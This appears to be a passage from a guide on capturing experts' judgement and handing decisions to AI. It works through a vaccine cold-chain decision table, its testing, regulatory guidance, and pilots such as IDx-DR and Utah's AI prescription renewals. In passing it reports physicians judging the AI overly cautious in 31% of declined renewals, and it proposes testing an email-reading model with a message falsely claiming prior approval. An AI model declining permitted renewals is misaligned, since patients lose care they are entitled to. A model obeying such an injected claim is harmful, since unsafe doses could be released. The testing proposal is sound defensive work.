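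Suppose 100 shipments spent 9 to 12 hours above 8 °C. The reviewer released 20 after checking that a second logger had stayed cool, and the plant destroyed the other 80. Laboratory tests found weak doses in one of the 20. A model trained only on the released shipments, without the second logger's readings, will estimate that 5% of such shipments contain weak doses. The true share among all 100 could be from 1%, if all 80 destroyed shipments were sound, to 81%, if none were.

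*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted cases a naive solution. It also describes how the gap in outcome data continues once a model makes the decisions, because outcomes are then recorded only for the cases the model accepts.

Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes if they assume that shipments with identical records were equally likely to be weak, whether or not the reviewer released them. The assumption fails if she knew something that is not in the record, and here she knew about the second logger. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) highlights this complication.

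The vaccine plant can easily remedy this by testing samples from a random share of rejected shipments before destroying them. To do the same, a bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. A court can hardly release defendants at random.

Another approach uses differences in how strict reviewers are. If the plant assigns shipments to reviewers at random, and one reviewer releases 90% while another releases 80%, the first reviewer's results give some evidence about shipments the second would have rejected.

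Where neither approach is possible, experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients when, because of their treatment, it is unknown whether they would have recovered. But a high score against such estimates shows only that the model agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

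### Reasons that fit but are not the expert's

A model can predict an expert's decisions well without following the expert's reasoning. The psychologist Paul Hoffman coined the term "paramorphic", which Dawes also uses, for formulas that reproduce a judge's ratings even though the judge doesn't do that arithmetic.

Written reasons make it easier to forget that different rules can fit the same past decisions. Shipments that stay warm for a long time usually also reach a high peak temperature. Two rules, "reject after 12 warm hours" and "reject above 15 °C", might therefore each match 95% of the reviewer's past decisions, and a language model could write a convincing justification for either. The rules give different answers for a shipment that reached 17 °C for one hour, so a trainee using the wrong rule would misjudge it.

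Asking the reviewer whether a rule sounds right has the same weakness as a leading question in an interview. A better test is to have her decide a few cases where the rules lead to different decisions. Until she has done so, the plant should label the reasons as inferred and keep them out of any file presented as a record of her reasoning.

### Consent and ownership

Keeping a fuller record of experts' work means monitoring them more closely. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo describing a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve". Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews.

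More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's employee-tracking programme. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme because the collected data had been visible across the company, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that Meta had suspended the programme.

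An employer usually owns the records its staff produce at work, but it doesn't own their skill. English courts let employees take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, a principle the Court of Appeal applied in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* in 1986. This principle does not settle whether an employer may keep a system that reproduces a former employee's judgement, or whether it owes her anything for it.

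European data protection authorities advise that employees can rarely consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer therefore usually needs a legal ground other than consent for recording, and must tell staff what it collects and why. For example, a vaccine plant has to record who released each batch, but training a model on that record is a new purpose.

The plant also has a practical reason to reach an agreement with its reviewers first. A reviewer who expects to lose her job because of the recordings can easily call the depot from her own phone, and the model's data will not include that call. The plant could promise not to use the recordings for appraisal, let reviewers correct the rules it infers, and pay them for the extra work.

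## Reusing and stress-testing captured judgement

Once the vaccine plant has captured its reviewers' judgement, through interviews or from their past decisions, it has to store that judgement in a form that colleagues or software can use. It also has to find out where the judgement fails, ideally before the plant releases weak doses.

### Five ways to store a judgement

| Form | How people read it | How they change it | How they audit it | How they misapply it |
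|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision table | Find the row that matches the case | Edit a row and check that it doesn't overlap another | Check that every combination of facts leads to one action | They force a case into a row although an important fact has no column |
| Rules in software | One at a time, which gets hard when hundreds interact | Add or delete a rule, then rerun old cases | Trace which rules the program used | They rely on a rule in a situation its author never considered |
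| Library of past cases | Look for the most similar case | Add new cases and retire old ones | Read the original evidence and the outcome | They match two cases that differ in the one fact that mattered |
| Fitted model | Through its predictions, unless it is a short formula | Refit it, which can alter any answer | Score it on cases it has not seen | They use it on a kind of case missing from its data |
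| Written guidance for a language model | As ordinary prose | Edit a sentence, with effects that are hard to predict | Run the same cases many times | They assume that the model follows every instruction |

A decision table suits the case of the misplaced temperature logger, because the decision depends on a few yes-or-no facts. A fitted model is better for estimating the loss of strength, which depends on how long the doses were warm and how warm they got. The plant can also combine forms, for example by using a language model to find out from the depot's emails whether the pallet was full, and then a table to determine the action. Only the reading of the emails would vary from one run to the next.

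Whatever the form, the plant should keep the original case and the reasons with it, which MYCIN's tetracycline rule lacked.

### The vaccine rule as a decision table

The reviewer's rule about misplaced loggers depends on three yes-or-no questions, which have eight possible combinations of answers. Her rule gave an action for only two of them, shown in rows A and B below, so the plant has to add actions for the other six.

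| Row | Did the reading rise by more than 3 °C in ten minutes and fall about as fast? | Was the pallet full? | Did the other logger stay within 2–8 °C? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Call the depot, then release |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Call the depot, then order a retest |
| C | Yes | No | Either | Pass to a reviewer |
| D | No | Either | Either | Pass to a reviewer |

The table also needs a label:

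- **Source:** an interview with one reviewer about one shipment. The 3 °C figure is her estimate.
- **Limits:** this vaccine only, on pallets that carry two loggers of the current type.
- **Owner:** the head of quality.
- **Expiry:** 1 December 2027, or the day the carrier changes its loggers or packaging, if that comes sooner. After that, every shipment goes to a reviewer until the owner renews the table.

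### Old shipments and a blind panel

The plant starts by running old shipments through the table and comparing the resulting actions with laboratory results. The shipment from the interview can't be one of them, because the rule was written to fit it.

*Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the EU's rules on drug manufacturing, contains strict standards for such tests. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of drug inspectorates, helped to draft it. It concerns AI models that learn from data, but its standards are also useful for a table. Test cases should cover common and rare variations. People who have seen the test cases should not help to train the model, unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't. The firm should also record how often it has used each set of test data. If the plant repairs its table after every failure on the same 60 shipments,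 the table will eventually pass on those 60 but may be no better on new ones.

Suppose the plant replays 60 shipments with a temperature spike. The table releases 38 of them, and all 38 had passed a laboratory test.

Next, five reviewers decide the same 60 shipments from the original files without seeing the table's answers. An outside expert then judges the cases where the answers differ, without knowing which answer came from the table, so the expert can't side with a colleague or defer to the software. Most of the five should be people who did not supply the rule, since the reviewer who gave it in the interview will probably agree with it.

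### Changing one fact at a time

The table correctly releases the shipment from the interview. The plant now changes one fact about that shipment at a time. Before each run, a reviewer writes down whether the new fact should change the action.

| Changed fact | Should the action change? | Action from the table |
|---|---|---|
| A different carrier brought the shipment | No | Release |
| The peak was 17 °C instead of 19 °C | No | Release |
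| The pallet was half full | Yes | Pass to a reviewer |
| The other logger reached 11 °C | Yes | Retest |
| The other logger's battery died an hour before the spike | Yes | **Release** |

The table fails when the other logger's battery dies early. Its file contains no reading outside 2–8 °C, so the software answers "yes" to the question about that range and releases the doses, even though nobody knows how warm the pallet got after the recording stopped. A reviewer would see that the curve stopped early, but may never have mentioned checking for this because it seemed too obvious.

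The plant repairs the table by rewriting the question to ask, "Did the other logger take readings throughout the spike, and did they all stay within 2–8 °C?" A dead battery in that logger now leads to a retest. The plant then replays the 60 old shipments. Suppose two of the 38 releases become retests because the other logger had stopped. The first replay missed the flaw because the doses in both shipments happened to be sound.

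### Gaps, rare cases and hostile ones

On paper the table has no gaps, because each of the eight combinations matches exactly one row. Ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 combinations, and the plant would need software to check them.

Some gaps arise because the table has no column for a relevant fact. Staff have to call the depot, for example, but the action in the table is the same whatever the depot replies. The table may also contradict other rules. If the head of quality has forbidden automatic release above 15 °C, the shipment that peaked at 19 °C falls under two conflicting instructions, and the plant has to decide which takes priority.

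Reviewers should also invent cases that the records lack. For example, the clocks on the two loggers might differ by an hour, so that the readings that seem to cover the spike come from another part of the journey. Some invented cases should involve cheating, because a carrier that has to pay for spoiled vaccine has a reason to put a logger next to an ice pack. The plant could guard against this by sealing one logger inside a box of doses, but not by rewording the table. If a language model reads the carrier's emails, the testers should also try a message claiming that the quality department has already approved the shipment.

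A language model can suggest hundreds of such cases, but PIC/S advises against using generative AI to produce test data or the correct answers, and expects a full justification from firms that do. The plant could let the AI suggest situations, have reviewers decide the right action, and report the results on these cases separately from the results on real shipments.

### Recording disagreement

If no one at the depot remembered the logger being removed, three of the five reviewers would still release the doses, because the other logger stayed cool. The other two would order a retest, because an unexplained spike could mean that both loggers are unreliable.

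If the plant recorded only the majority view, a later user would think the question had an agreed answer. The plant should record both views with their reasons, and add a row that sends such shipments to a reviewer. Retests of these shipments may eventually show which view was right.

### Testing before anyone knows the right answer

Even when the outcome of a decision is late or missing, a firm can test whether an answer stays the same or changes when it should, and whether it meets requirements that experts wrote beforehand. These tests can expose faults, but they don't measure accuracy.

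*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to test a single recommendation from a language model. It defines the recommendation's warrant as the range of situations in which the recommendation has support, and estimates that range with four tests. The examples below apply the tests to a choice between release and retest.

| Test | What the tester does | Example | Warrant if the answer changes |
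|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Repeats the question | Asks 20 times | None |
| T1 | Changes something irrelevant | Lists "retest" before "release" | None |
| T2 | Makes the case more specific | Adds that the pallet travelled in July | Conditional |
| T3 | Moves to a broader or related case | Asks about another vaccine with the same storage limits | Basic |

A recommendation that passes all four tests has strong warrant. Experts sorted 40 test questions by warrant beforehand, and the average rating never fell from one category to the next for any of six models. In a separate set of 100 questions, recommendations with stronger warrant also had more agreement among people. This held for all seven models tested and was statistically significant for six.

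Agreement among people is weak evidence of correctness, since they can share a mistake. A model can also pass the tests by keeping the same answer when it should change. One that recommended release for every shipment would pass all four and get the highest rating. A firm should therefore use the tests to find weak recommendations rather than to certify good ones, and should also test changes that ought to reverse the answer, such as a dead battery.

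The firm should also store each recommendation with its date and score it once the outcome is known. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. It notes that such comparisons help to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it.

### A test in complex lung cancer

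In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used captured judgement to mark treatment plans for lung cancer cases with no single right answer. They tested MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE), developed by a Beijing hospital and the company Medlinker. MCE lists possible treatments, what doctors must establish before each can go ahead, and what to do if they can't.

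One patient was a 68-year-old who needed continuous oxygen and whose cancer had possibly returned after surgery. MCE ranked cautious local radiotherapy first. It kept more intensive treatment as an option, depending on further tests, and gentler palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback.

Twenty senior physicians from six disciplines wrote the marking scheme. For each of 40 unpublished cases they set six requirements, 240 in all, without seeing any of the plans. They classed 139 as acceptable and 101 as acceptable only under certain conditions, and recorded reasonable disagreements. MCE had no access to the scheme. The score for each plan is:

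score = 100 × Σ *wᵢrᵢ* / (2 × Σ *wᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how well the plan meets requirement *i*, and Σ sums over the requirements that apply. The weight *wᵢ* is 2 for requirements about reassessing the patient and 3 for the rest. Suppose a case has five requirements with weight 3 and one with weight 2. A plan that fully meets three of the weight-3 requirements, partly meets the other two and misses the weight-2 requirement scores 100 × (18 + 6) / 34, or about 71.

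The researchers then asked 250 physicians to write plans for nine cases each: three alone, three with reference material from MCE's knowledge base, and three with MCE's report.

| Who wrote the plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 53.4 |
| Physicians with reference material | 61.1 |
| Physicians with MCE | 66.3 |
| MCE alone, in the same format | About 85 |

Physicians using MCE improved most at naming alternative treatments and the conditions for each. But their plans still left out much of what MCE included when used alone. In some earlier trials, doctors using AI also scored lower than the AI alone.

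Captured knowledge seems to have contributed more to MCE's score than self-checking did. The score fell by 16.6 points when Wang and colleagues removed the component that supplies prior knowledge from several disciplines, and by 3.6 points when they removed the steps in which MCE simulates, criticises and repairs its own plans. They ran each version only once per case.

The main weakness is the score, which is meant to measure completeness. In 36 tests, the researchers deleted relevant content from a plan, which should have lowered its score. The score fell in 20 tests, rose in 15 and stayed the same in one. Three AI models did the scoring, and they may favour plans that read like their own. Two surgeons also rated 120 plans, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the score, which gives it some support.

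MCE also had trouble when the facts of a case changed. Of its plans for 48 altered versions of cases, 13 met all the requirements, 23 needed clinical review and 12 had at least one clear gap, usually in the prerequisites, the order of treatment or the fallback. These counts are uncertain because the physicians who checked them agreed with the AI judges on only about 40% of individual requirements.

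Every case had already been used to develop or evaluate MCE, so the trial didn't test how it handles new patients. No patient's treatment depended on the plans. The trial is good evidence that MCE helps physicians write fuller plans, but not that patients would do better.

### What to record when the system changes

When the vaccine plant corrects its table, it should record the old and new wording, the failure that prompted the change, the tests it reran and who approved the result. It should also list the shipments it released under the old version while a logger was not working, because some of those doses may still be in clinics' refrigerators.

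Draft Annex 22 would require much of this for AI models in drug manufacturing. Firms would have to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, including physical objects that supply the model's data. They would then have to assess whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to. A new type of logger would count as a change even if the model stayed the same. The model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a plant would need to measure its reviewers' error rate first.

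None of this is binding yet. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the annex was still a draft in November 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) said in its June minutes that it expected publication in early 2027. The draft would keep language models out of critical uses, but the final text may differ, since GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing that exclusion.

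In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, in April 2026. Under the new guidance, a bank would normally validate a model before first use, document its assumptions and expert judgements, monitor its results, and analyse any use beyond its original purpose. If the bank customises a supplier's model, it should document and justify the adjustments. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

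The form in which a firm stores a judgement affects which of these rules apply.

| Form | US bank guidance | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision table or fixed rules | Excluded, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them | Excluded, since they do not learn from data |
| Library of past cases | Depends on the software that searches it | Depends on the software that searches it |
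| Fitted model | Covered | Covered in critical uses, if it stops learning before use and always gives the same output for the same input |
| Written guidance for a language model | Excluded | Not for critical uses |

A bank could therefore move a lending policy from a fitted model into instructions for a language model, and the guidance would no longer apply even though borrowers would be treated the same. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for systems that the guidance excludes.

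The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework in November 2026 to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

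Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before deployment and after a material change, including what the system should and shouldn't be used for, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework creates no new requirements, but a bank that can't answer these questions should expect a difficult examination.

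When a firm writes guidance for a language model, it also needs to record the exact version of the model. If the supplier updates the model, the same instructions may produce different decisions, so the firm should rerun its tests even if the guidance hasn't changed.

### Drift, and reviewers who know only the rule

A judgement can become wrong when conditions change, which engineers call drift, and a similar failure can occur when a firm uses a system somewhere new. Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of departures from procedure. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But when a consultant compared several months of ratings by site, one site's ratings were always medium or low. The tool's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool gave low ratings to incident reports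 that lacked words such as "sterile", and it missed some serious incidents. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at any site not covered by the training data.

The vaccine plant could look for similar patterns by counting the shipments under each row of its table, by carrier and month. Suppose row A rises from 3% to 9% of one carrier's shipments. The carrier's drivers may have started taking loggers out more often, or the carrier may have fitted loggers that react faster to warm air. With faster loggers, a rise of 3 °C in ten minutes may no longer mean that anyone opened the box.

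Someone still has to recognise that the rule is wrong, which is harder for reviewers who learned their job from it. They lose skill by relying on automation, and they may also never have learned to read a curve any other way. Suppose that after six years, four of the plant's five reviewers have trained on the table. If the table is wrong about the new loggers, a blind panel may still support it by four votes to one, and the plant may overrule the only reviewer who is right.

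The plant can reduce this risk by having trainees judge old curves with known laboratory results before they see the table. It can also invite panel members from a plant that doesn't use the table. But these members may have learned similar habits, so the plant should keep retesting a random sample of the shipments the table releases.

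## When AI may decide alone, and who answers for it

When software releases shipments under the vaccine plant's table of rules, no reviewer checks them before the doses leave. If the plant wants an AI to do the same for more of its work, it must first decide how much evidence to require and who will answer for a wrong release.

### Handing over in stages

A firm can hand over a decision gradually, so that each stage supplies evidence for the next. The vaccine plant might begin with one vaccine, and only with pallets that have two working loggers and a peak temperature below 15 °C. The AI may release these doses but not reject them, and it passes any shipment it doesn't release to a reviewer.

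| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records a decision that nobody sees | Decide every shipment as before |
| Full review | Recommends release | Approve or refuse each release before the truck leaves |
| Sampled review | Releases doses itself | Check a random tenth of its releases and send samples for a retest |
| Monitoring | Releases doses itself | Watch monthly figures and complaints, and retest a few shipments at random |

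Silent running gives the fairest comparison because the reviewers don't see the AI's answer, so it can't influence theirs. During full review, some of their agreement with the AI may come from anchoring on its answer.

The plant should write its stopping rule before the first stage, because managers who have come to depend on the savings may otherwise explain a failure away. The rule could, for example, require full review of every shipment after one confirmed release of weak doses or the introduction of a new type of logger. The plant also needs to keep enough reviewers to carry out the rule. If it handles 90 shipments a day and has kept one reviewer, who can check 30, the other 60 will have to wait.

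### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the AI makes no wrong release in *n* shipments. Its true error rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the error rate *p* at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 1%. The plant needs about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

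| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Cases needed with no failures found, if checks catch only 40% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 150 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 750 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,500 |

The choice of row matters most. If the reviewer is wrong about 5% of shipments, 60 clean cases are enough to suggest that the AI is no worse than she is. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is much stricter than any standard the plant has applied to her, though it may be right for an error that could repeat across every shipment in the country.

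Good systems can fail such a test. An AI that makes one error in 10,000 shipments has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in a test of 3,000. If the plant then extends the test until the figures look acceptable, bad systems get extra chances to pass, so the plant should fix the number of cases and the permitted failures in advance.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Three thousand shipments in a mild spring are weak evidence of how the AI will perform in a July heatwave, and the count starts again when the supplier changes the model.

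Sampled review is slow to find rare errors for the same reason. Suppose the AI releases 2,000 shipments a month and one release in 1,000 is wrong. Reviewers who check 5% of the shipments see 100 a month, so there is about a 10% chance of the sample including an error in any month.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. The authorisation covered one type of camera and adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

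Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Of the 819 with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. Sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target.

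The FDA therefore accepted a system that misses about one case in eight. That is easier to defend because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients should return within a year, and many of them would otherwise not have their eyes examined. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, which enrolled 164 young people with diabetes, everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who had to visit a specialist.

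The system remains on sale in the United States as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competitors.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on prescription refills, a decision that normally needs a prescriber. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The pilot, run by Doctronic, began in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

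The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

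The agreement hands over the decision in phases:

1. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients averaged little more than one per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the rule, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to phase two. The office also removed two drugs from the list. If 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would still be about 1.2%.

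Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the pilot's first five months, which the state published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and escalated on clinical grounds.

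Whether 91% or 97% is the right figure could determine when an AI moves to the next stage. Utah's newer pilots for first prescriptions require at least 95% agreement, which Doctronic would miss at 91% and meet at 97%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, finds that physicians agree with one another at about the same rate as in these results.

But agreement is weak evidence of safety. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier results will no longer describe the system in use.

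The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about patient safety at the time, but it means the pilot had produced no evidence about renewals without prior review. Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported the May results. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the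 office.

Utah has meanwhile approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). In October the state also approved the first AI to write initial prescriptions, for acne, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

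The acne pilot has stricter conditions than Doctronic's. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the company, Nolla Health, needs 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must not miss any "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. The state requires companies in such pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full review.

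### Aviation's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people keep.

| Level | EASA's category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The AI supplies or organises information |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The AI helps a person choose what to do |
| 2A | Cooperation | The AI carries out tasks under a person's direction |
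| 2B | Collaboration | The AI and a person work towards a shared goal and adjust the plan together |
| 3A | Advanced automation with supervision | The AI decides and acts, and a person can override it |
| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

Air traffic supervisors decide when to split a busy block of airspace between two controllers and when to merge it again. Mussi and colleagues describe a planned AI system that would predict when a split is necessary and either recommend it or carry it out. The version that recommends splits would be at level 1B, while the version that carries them out could reach level 3A. With the latter, the supervisor would need time to notice and reverse a bad split while aircraft were moving through the airspace.

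EASA's 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It has defined the last steps of the handover but has not yet explained how a system would qualify for them. Utah, by contrast, set the conditions for its last phase before the first patient used the system.

### Why people want a human to decide

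Defenders of human decisions often begin with responsibility. If a decision harms someone, somebody must answer for it, and software can't lose a licence or pay compensation.

The objection is that the person who answers for a decision need not be the person who made it. A hospital can be liable for a nurse's mistake even if its directors never met the patient. Putting a human name on a decision may also achieve little. Each renewal in Utah carries a physician's name, but under the Doctronic agreement the licensing division will not discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal is being its named prescriber. The office's FAQ nevertheless describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". Patients can still sue, so somebody answers for harm, though perhaps not the physician named on the label.

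People can also use facts outside the record. A family doctor, for example, may remember that a patient's husband has just died.

But an organisation can use such facts without having a person decide every case if it lets people interrupt the AI. Utah's pharmacists can send any AI renewal to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any time. Human prescribers often lack complete information too. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's AI should have access to patients' existing health records, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) took into account how much information prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. The premise still holds to some extent where only an expert would see that a fact matters, as when a patient has no reason to ask for a doctor because they don't know that a new symptom is a side effect.

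The last premise is that people affected by a decision can argue with a person in a way they can't with a score. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* criticises research on oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the AI. It also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help to change it.

But a benefits claimant rarely meets the officer who clicks "approve". An appeal to someone with time to listen and power to change the result may give her a better hearing than a hurried first decision by a human. However, many people never appeal, and some harm happens before they can. The premise therefore supports a human hearing before decisions that are hard to undo, such as removing a child from a family, and a good appeal system for most others.

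### The case against compulsory review

Compulsory review can lower accuracy, although supporters can reply that it is still worthwhile if it stops the costliest mistakes.

Green objects that human review makes weak systems look legitimate. A council might not buy software that wrongly refuses one claim in ten if the software acted alone, but might accept it if an official had to sign each refusal. If the official can't spot the errors, the signature only makes the purchase easier to defend. Green would require a public body to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and face public scrutiny before adopting the system.

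This is a strong argument against untested review, but it does not support automation, since software too poor to use with a reviewer is usually too poor to use without one. Green's remedy also takes time and money, and a small council may have too few cases to prove that its officers catch rare errors.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

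In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. Investigators criticised the driver, but they also found that the software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

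One reply to Elish is to keep the operator but change who takes the blame. An employer could promise not to discipline a reviewer for missing an error she could not realistically have caught, and could pay any damages itself. The safety driver's conduct also shows that operators are sometimes at fault. But a firm that gives a reviewer 96 seconds for each case and then blames her for a mistake is using her as Elish describes.

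### Making the firm answer, whoever decides

A regulator can avoid much of this dispute by holding the firm responsible for the result, whether a person or an AI made the decision. The firm then has a reason to keep reviewers where they catch errors and to use other controls where they don't.

Financial regulators moved towards this position in 2026. In February, firms told the Bank of England that AI agents were straining existing controls (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). Those firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, so their complaint alone was weak evidence.

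In May, however, officials agreed with part of it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered human checks of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the Financial Stability Board.

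Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, returned to the subject in a June speech to central bankers about AI agents (Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*). Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic".

None of these officials proposed leaving AI unsupervised. Advisers to banks are also cautious. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes one warning that banks should keep "some minimum level of human on the loop". A partner at the consultancy Bain adds that a bank that cannot control its AI or verify its outputs could face significant liability.

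Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime already makes individuals answer for a process. Each senior manager in a financial firm is responsible for a defined area. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. He had not made sure that the bank was managing its main supplier properly.

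AI makes "reasonable steps" harder to define. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects monitoring and management information to be essential, as they were for older systems, but thinks the regime doesn't fully settle what is required for tools that replace human decisions altogether. Suppose a bank tests its lending AI thoroughly and the AI still refuses thousands of sound applicants for a reason nobody foresaw. The senior manager may have taken every reasonable step. If so, no individual is accountable for the harm, although the bank may still have to compensate the applicants.

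Holding a firm responsible also works poorly if the firm has no money. A start-up may close rather than pay a large fine that a bank could afford. Utah therefore requires companies in its clinical pilots to insure against harm from the AI, or to set aside their own funds, before they enrol patients.

### Liability for following or overriding the AI

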